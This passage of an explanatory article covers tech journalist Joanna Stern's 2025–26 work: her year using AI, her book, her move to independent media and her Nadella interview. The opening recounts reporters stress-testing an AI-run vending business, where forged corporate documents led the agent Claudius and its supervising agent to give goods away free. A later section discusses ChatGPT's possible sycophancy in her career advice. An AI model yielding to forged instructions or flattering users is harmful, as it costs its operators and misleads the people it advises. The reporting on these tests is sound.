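After a week, Anthropic introduced a second version, which replaced the underlying model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the newer Sonnet 4.5 and added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius. For a while, Claudius again turned down requests for discounts and special orders. Then Long came back with forged corporate documents. Claudius passed them on to Seymour Cash, which accepted them after some discussion, and everything was free again.

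Stern thought the experiment was "a complete disaster," but Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, thought it was progress. He said that earlier models would have done far worse and that each failure was something to fix, and he expected that a model like Claudius would one day "make you a lot of money." Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius failed because weeks of conversation had filled its context window, the text a model can consider at once, making it easier for the model to lose track of its goals. Graham added that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use.

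The context window may be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. Claudius also had no dependable way to tell real instructions from invented ones, which would have been a problem even with an empty context window. Anthropic changed the model and the management at the same time, so it's unclear from the three weeks which change made the second version sturdier. Dozens of reporters were competing to bankrupt the business, so the test is a poor guide to how much money an agent would lose in an ordinary workplace. It's better evidence of what happens when people try to cheat an agent, which a business that takes orders from the public has to expect from some customers.

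Stern softened her verdict slightly within weeks. In her newsletter of January 1, 2026, *Not Another Year-End Email*, she wrote that agents had begun to work, "Kinda," and referred readers to the vending machine story.

Andon Labs later tested an agent called Vendo on about 25 Fortune journalists, who had it buy supplies for a conference and immediately tried to break it. Fortune (2026) reported that Vendo refused to order edible insects, firearms or marijuana. Refusing a few outlandish orders is easier than holding out against three weeks of argument, so the two trials don't show how much agents improved in between. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune that AI does better at running simpler businesses. The company had by then also tried a café and a shop, which he described as messier than vending machines.

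### Signing off

Stern published her last column as a full-time Journal employee, "I'm Signing Off From This Column After 12 Years," on February 6, 2026. She wrote it as a letter to her younger self, who was in her first month on the job and had just reviewed a vibrating fork. Gruber recommended the video version for its Velveeta gag alone.

"I've seen some things," Stern told her younger self. This time she counted 167 newsletters and nearly 450 videos, rather than the 400 videos she had cited in her note to colleagues. She had also used the word "Apple" more than 750 times, and Elmer-DeWitt singled it out in his headline, *In 12 years at the WSJ, Joanna Stern wrote the word 'Apple'*. Apple mostly sells devices.

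## What did she learn from a year of living with AI, and what has she done since?

Throughout 2025, while she was also testing Neo and stocking the vending machine, Stern used AI in as many parts of her life as she could. Harper published her account of the year, *I Am Not a Robot: My Year Using AI to Do (Almost) Everything*, on May 12, 2026.

In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, she said executives and academics had been telling her for more than two years that AI would affect every part of people's lives, so she decided to try it in every part of her own. She first planned to do this "for a while," but it became a yearlong project with a book contract.

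As the "almost" in the subtitle indicates, Stern did not hand everything over to AI. In Semafor's *Joanna Stern on how AI told her to quit* (2026), she said that if she had handed her life over completely, she would have ended up "divorced, homeless." She didn't let AI answer every text and email, because its replies sounded generic and she thought her family and friends deserved her own voice. She also ignored its ideas about her hair, which included a bob. She was less careful with her savings, and admitted in *Lessons from a Laundry-Folding Robot*, a newsletter written during the experiment, that AI was managing "probably too much" of her money.

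Stern decided case by case whether to follow AI's suggestions. She told McKinsey that agreeing to all of them would have destroyed her life. Her year shows how AI served a skeptical professional who could overrule it.

### Scans and second opinions

AI helped read Stern's mammogram. The software, Transpara, worked alongside a radiologist's own review, according to StationLM's *Does Anyone Want AI Wearables?*, an automated digest of a podcast interview with her. Kirkus Reviews' *I Am Not a Robot* reports that she found a less welcome use at the dentist, where AI imaging led to upselling. In both cases, software marks suspicious spots on an image, but a dentist can also sell the treatment for them.

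At home, Stern asked chatbots about symptoms. She told McKinsey that they were often right about her own illnesses and a rash on one of her sons, but that it was still important to get a doctor's opinion. Without a count of their errors, it is hard to judge how far other people can rely on them. Her mammogram also can't show whether the software finds more cancers among women in general.

Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, gave Stern a different argument for medical AI. He said most people in Africa never meet what Americans would call a doctor, and he expects AI on mobile devices to bring them care. A chatbot that is a poor substitute for Stern's doctor might still be a large improvement for someone without a doctor.

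### A week of Waymos

For spring break, Stern took her wife and two young sons to Phoenix, where they traveled only in driverless Waymo taxis. She told Semafor that this was "miserable" with small children because she had to reinstall the car seat for each ride. Her wife, a nervous passenger, was frightened, but her younger son fell asleep within five minutes of getting in.

Stern wrote that she had been "genuinely scared" in a Waymo only once, on a ride with her older son, then seven. The car braked sharply and veered to within a few feet of a concrete wall. According to Publishers Weekly's *I Am Not a Robot* (2026), it was apparently reacting to Stern's own videographer, who was leaning out of another car's window.

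If that explanation is right, a family on an ordinary holiday would not have had the same scare, because nobody would have been filming them from the next lane. But people do lean out of car windows, and a driverless taxi has to cope with that without heading for a wall. The incident is better evidence of how a Waymo handles an unusual sight than of how often its passengers are in danger, which a week of rides could not measure.

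Stern was more struck by her sons' calm. She realized they would grow up trusting machines with their lives and hardly think about it.

### The bracelet

For much of the year Stern wore a Bee, a bracelet that records what its owner says and hears. AI turns the recording into a transcript, and Bee then deletes the audio. It uses the transcripts to produce summaries of the day and reminders of things the wearer promised to do. Stern was surprised by how many of her promises she had forgotten. She also learned that she swore 15 times a day on average, often at technology that didn't work.

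She thought the bracelet was useful but called it "a surveillance device, to be clear." Late in 2025 Amazon bought the company that made it, so a year of her family's conversations passed to a business she had not chosen. Her wife, her children and anyone else she spoke to had even less say. Deleting the audio protects them a little, but then nobody can check a doubtful line in a transcript against what the person said.

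At a public event in May 2026, she used the bracelet as an example of how people must adapt to AI to get the most from it. The Computer History Museum's *A Year With AI* (2026) paraphrases her as saying that they have to become a data set.

### Robots that fold and cook

Stern folds laundry on Sunday nights, and she wanted a robot to do it. In the summer she found a startup with a simple machine, two robotic arms connected to a laptop, and brought the machine into her house. It could fold only T-shirts. Shirts landed differently each time, so the robot had to work out how to straighten each one, which could take up to seven minutes.

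Neo had folded a shirt in two minutes, but a person was controlling it. The slower robot worked by itself, which makes it more impressive as AI, but it still wasn't much help with laundry. Stern told McKinsey that robots were "a long way out" from doing even this simple task.

A cooking robot worked but took up a lot of room in the kitchen, according to StationLM. Stern thought an AI toothbrush was not ready for sale.

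### The AI boyfriend

Stern also wanted to understand why people fall for chatbots. She tried several companion services, including Replika, which she said became sexual very quickly. She got further with ChatGPT after she gave it a personality and emotions. She took this "boyfriend," represented by an iPhone on a tripod in a car seat, on a two-night trip and talked to it for a four-hour drive. She told Semafor that it "listened better than any human," which she called "terrifying."

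When she got home she put the phone away, and she never introduced the boyfriend to her children. She also interviewed people who had been through AI psychosis, an informal name for losing touch with reality while using a chatbot heavily over a long period. She didn't think she had come close to it, because she always knew what she was talking to, but she said she could see how it happened.

Stern fears that the next generation could spend hours in a relationship with no friction in it. She is extrapolating from her own experience as a happily married adult who went on the trip to write about it, and her two nights with a phone are weak evidence about a lonely teenager who talks to one every evening. Still, she felt drawn in even with a deadline and a family to go home to, so it would be rash to assume that a teenager wouldn't.

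Kirkus quotes her conclusion that a connection with a machine is no substitute for "messy, inconvenient, irreplaceable human intimacy." She then pleaded with readers not to have sex with their smartphones.

### Back to college

Stern's other worry about young people came from a class at Union College, her alma mater. She soon noticed that nobody had done the reading, because ChatGPT had summarized it. She turned in an AI-written research proposal and got a B+. A student named Grace, who had been using AI for research and much of her writing, told her, "I'm not doing the thinking." Grace had since made herself stop, partly because her parents were paying for her to learn.

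Stern's own use of AI was similar to Grace's. She estimated that the book would have taken at least six months longer without it. She used it to analyze interview transcripts, organize her ideas and help with editing, but did the writing herself. One difference is that Stern had already spent two decades learning to report and write, while Grace was at college to learn skills of that kind.

### ChatGPT's career advice

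At the end of the year, Stern asked ChatGPT whether she should leave the Journal. She had already asked many people, including Ben Smith, Semafor's editor-in-chief, who later interviewed her about it. They gave her ideas but wouldn't tell her what to do. She thought this was because they would feel bad if it went wrong. So she uploaded her notes, and ChatGPT told her to quit.

Stern described this to Smith as "the one big decision where I actually did trust AI." Everyone else had advised her to trust her gut, but she said it "just wants a burrito" and she was too anxious for it to be any use, whereas ChatGPT had no anxiety.

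ChatGPT may have had a different weakness, since chatbots are prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Stern had been thinking about leaving for a long time, and she wrote the notes. ChatGPT could have picked up her inclination from them and returned it as a firm recommendation, and being free of anxiety would not have prevented that. Stern has come close to making this objection herself. She told McKinsey that when you ask AI for certain kinds of advice, "it really is a mirror," and she told Smith that she had known the answer in her gut after all. Show notes for her appearance on The Jordan Harbinger Show describe a chatbot therapist that never calls an idea dumb as "a mirror with a subscription plan."

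Smith said he would probably have given her the same advice but had felt that it was "socially inappropriate." This supports ChatGPT's answer somewhat, though Smith was hardly neutral, since he had hoped she would join Semafor. ChatGPT's advice could also have been both sycophantic and right. One way to test for sycophancy would be to give it the same notes, add that she wanted to stay, and see whether its advice changed.

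Stern's explanation for her friends' caution is also a reason to take it seriously. People who would feel responsible for a bad outcome have a reason to think hard before they speak, while ChatGPT would face no consequences if her company failed.

### How reviewers received the book

The book became a New York Times bestseller, according to her Science Friday biography, and reviewers mostly liked it. Publishers Weekly praised its "balanced, clear-eyed assessments." The Paper's *In 'I Am Not a Robot,' AI gets weirdly, wonderfully personal* said the best parts were those where the technology ran into family life, and that the book worked because Stern understood that AI is "both amazing and dumb as a bag of rocks."

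The subject made some reviewers self-conscious. Book and Film Globe's critic asked a chatbot for an opening line for the review *She Is Not a Robot* and got one about outsourcing your soul to a silicon chip. O'Connor's review, *Let AI do it*, has an editor's note above it stating that neither he nor his editor used AI.

A review excerpted on Book Marks, a website that collects book reviews, called Stern "exactly the sort of writer you want to read" on how useful AI can be in real life. It described the book as a performance in which she works out whether different kinds of AI are good for "her, as an individual," which is a fair description of what her evidence can show. The reviewer also thought the book showed how inadequate "A.I." is as an umbrella term. Software that reads a mammogram has little in common with a chatbot boyfriend, so a year with both can't produce one verdict on AI. Kirkus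 found the book amusing and thought-provoking, and meant it kindly when it called the experiment "semi-scientific." The term is generous, since Stern was both the experimenter and the only subject.

Stern promoted the book at the Computer History Museum on May 19, where Nilay Patel, her former colleague at Engadget and The Verge, interviewed her. The conversation is a good source for her views, but an interviewer who didn't know her might have pressed her harder.

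### Leaving the Journal

Stern asked ChatGPT for advice last, after consulting others, but she had her own reasons for leaving the Journal. She told Semafor that building something new at an old media organization "can take a really long time with a really slow infrastructure," and that she would not get all of the financial benefits. With her own company, she could keep the income from subscriptions, video advertising, sponsorship and small events. She might earn more than at the Journal, even with a smaller audience.

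AI tools were another reason she went independent. While writing the book, she had hired fact-checkers, an illustrator and a designer, and AI had helped her draft some of the contracts. She realized she was already managing a very small business. Other journalists had already gone independent, and Kara Swisher had been telling her to do it for about five years. Stern never asked Swisher about the final decision because she knew what Swisher would say.

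At the beginning of April 2026, Stern's new company had made "$0," and she said that betting on yourself feels terrible at four in the morning.

By then she also had a role at NBC News, which the network had announced on March 17. According to the memo that Roush reprinted, she would work across all of the network's platforms, including a subscription product, in "a new model" for working with independent journalists. Stern appears regularly on *Today* and *NBC Nightly News*. The job gives her a much larger audience than a new newsletter could expect, and she still owns the newsletter.

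### The New Things

Stern launched the company's website and YouTube channel in April 2026. According to the About page, quoted in TidBITS's *Joanna Stern Launches Independent Media Outlet New Things*, tech should be for the reader, "not AI agents, not the companies making the products." The company's slogan describes its work as tech journalism for humans who like fun. Stern told Nieman Lab that the word "humans" is "a reaction to AI slop," the low-quality machine-made material that has filled the internet.

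Stern promises that she or a human on her team writes every word at her company, including "every bad joke" (Reece, 2026, *Joanna Stern launching her new website and YouTube channel*). Humans also do the thinking and reporting and decide what is true. But she adds that "we're using AI all day over here."

Most of that use is administrative. Stern told Semafor that she usually has Claude working on something all day, such as collecting insurance quotes or finding people to contact. She guessed that it was doing 80 percent of the work she would otherwise have had to do. She joked that AI was her co-founder, then took it back and gave the credit to David Hall, her video producer. She doesn't ask Claude how to spend the company's money. She consults human experts as well as Claude on marketing, sales and personnel questions, and she told HerMoney that she still needs a person to say when a legal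 deal deserves a closer look.

The rule is clear about writing sentences, but less so about the work that comes before. If Claude suggests whom to call for a story, it somewhat influences the reporting, even if Stern makes the call and writes every word. She also now depends on a product from Anthropic, a company she covers. She is open about this, so readers can at least take it into account.

### Her views on AI in 2026

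Stern is hopeful about wearable devices. In April she told Semafor that people were heading toward a device that listens to them all day and lets them talk to an AI assistant. She was already wearing Meta's Ray-Ban glasses every weekend to film her children and ask questions. But she expected such devices to be accessories to the smartphone, which has the battery, sensors and connection they need. Smith, who hoped to be rid of his phone, disagreed. In May she called the phone "the pinnacle computer," though she also predicted that the next generation of computing might move beyond screens. In June, NPR interviewed her about another wearable device in *Are Snap's $2,195 smart glasses the next big thing in tech?* (Inskeep, 2026).

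She is "obsessed" with humanoid robots but doubts that they will sell. In the April interview, she said they were not living up to the hype and would be "way too expensive." She often cheers for a robot struggling with the laundry, but she doesn't expect buyers to be as forgiving of an expensive machine that can't do the job.

Stern is also concerned about where AI gets its answers. She used to listen to podcasts in the car, and she now spends some of that time talking to ChatGPT or Claude. They give her information that may have come from another journalist's interview, but she doesn't hear whose. "I don't know the actual truth source of that," she said. She has an interest in this as a publisher, because people who get her reporting from a chatbot may never subscribe. Her listeners also have an interest, because it's hard to judge a claim without knowing who made it, and they can't follow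 a link while driving.

She has been more reserved on the largest questions. She told McKinsey that the future would probably be "somewhere in the middle" between dystopia and utopia, and that she wanted "a moment of pause from leaders" competing to build the best models. In context, she was asking executives to think about the wider effects, not to stop development. At the museum, she said AI companies want to build something smarter than any human, but existing models can already do enough. She was also optimistic there about safer transportation, better education and discoveries in health care.

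### Nadella and the untrustworthy agent

By the fall, Stern's coverage of new computers included the risks of AI agents. In October, she interviewed Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, after the company introduced the Surface Laptop Ultra, a $2,600 machine that can run powerful AI models without an internet connection. She usually sees him every couple of years to talk about computers. This time, she wrote, "the stakes felt higher," because people were increasingly afraid of rogue agents, and Windows runs on more than a billion computers that such agents might attack or work from.

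In *Microsoft CEO on rogue AI agents, super laptops and Clippy* (Stern, 2026), Nadella told Stern that he thinks of all agents, or all models, "as insider risk." The term comes from corporate security, where it refers to the harm that someone with legitimate access can do, such as an employee with a key card. An agent that handles a user's email and files already has access to them, so a password won't stop it from misusing them.

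Microsoft's answer is to treat each agent as a separate worker. Windows will give it its own identity, so that its actions can be told apart from the user's, and run it in an isolated environment with limited permissions. Security software will monitor it. Stern asked Nadella whether people would need antivirus protection for their AI. "100%," he said, naming Microsoft's Defender, which he said flags and shuts down an agent that tries something unauthorized.

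Both the warning about agents and the proposed solution come from Nadella. Stern called his distrust of agents "a striking admission" from someone who sells both the models and the operating system, and she described safety as his "big bet." She ran AI models on the laptop herself, but that didn't test whether Windows could contain a hostile one. Nadella's warning carries some weight because it is awkward for his business, but his confidence in Defender deserves less because he was promoting it.

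Stern also asked Nadella whether AI is going to kill us, though asking doesn't commit her to a view. In her introduction, she mentioned the question after Microsoft's partnership with Nvidia and before Clippy, the cartoon paper clip that once offered help to Microsoft Office users.

### Thirty-two thousand folds

A week later she was reviewing Apple's first folding iPhone. Stern (2026), in *iPhone Duo review*, describes seven days with the phone, including a trip on the Hudson River to try its screens and cameras. Her team had built a machine to open and close it while she slept, and over four nights the machine folded the phone more than 32,000 times. Wallace (2026), in *After 32,000 folds, iPhone Duo's hinge serves up a big surprise*, reported that the hinge held up surprisingly well.

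For someone who opens a phone 100 times a day, that is almost 11 months of folding, far more than a reviewer could normally do before a deadline. But it doesn't reproduce the effects of pockets, dust and drops over that time. The video was free, while the "premium, human-written words" were for paying subscribers.
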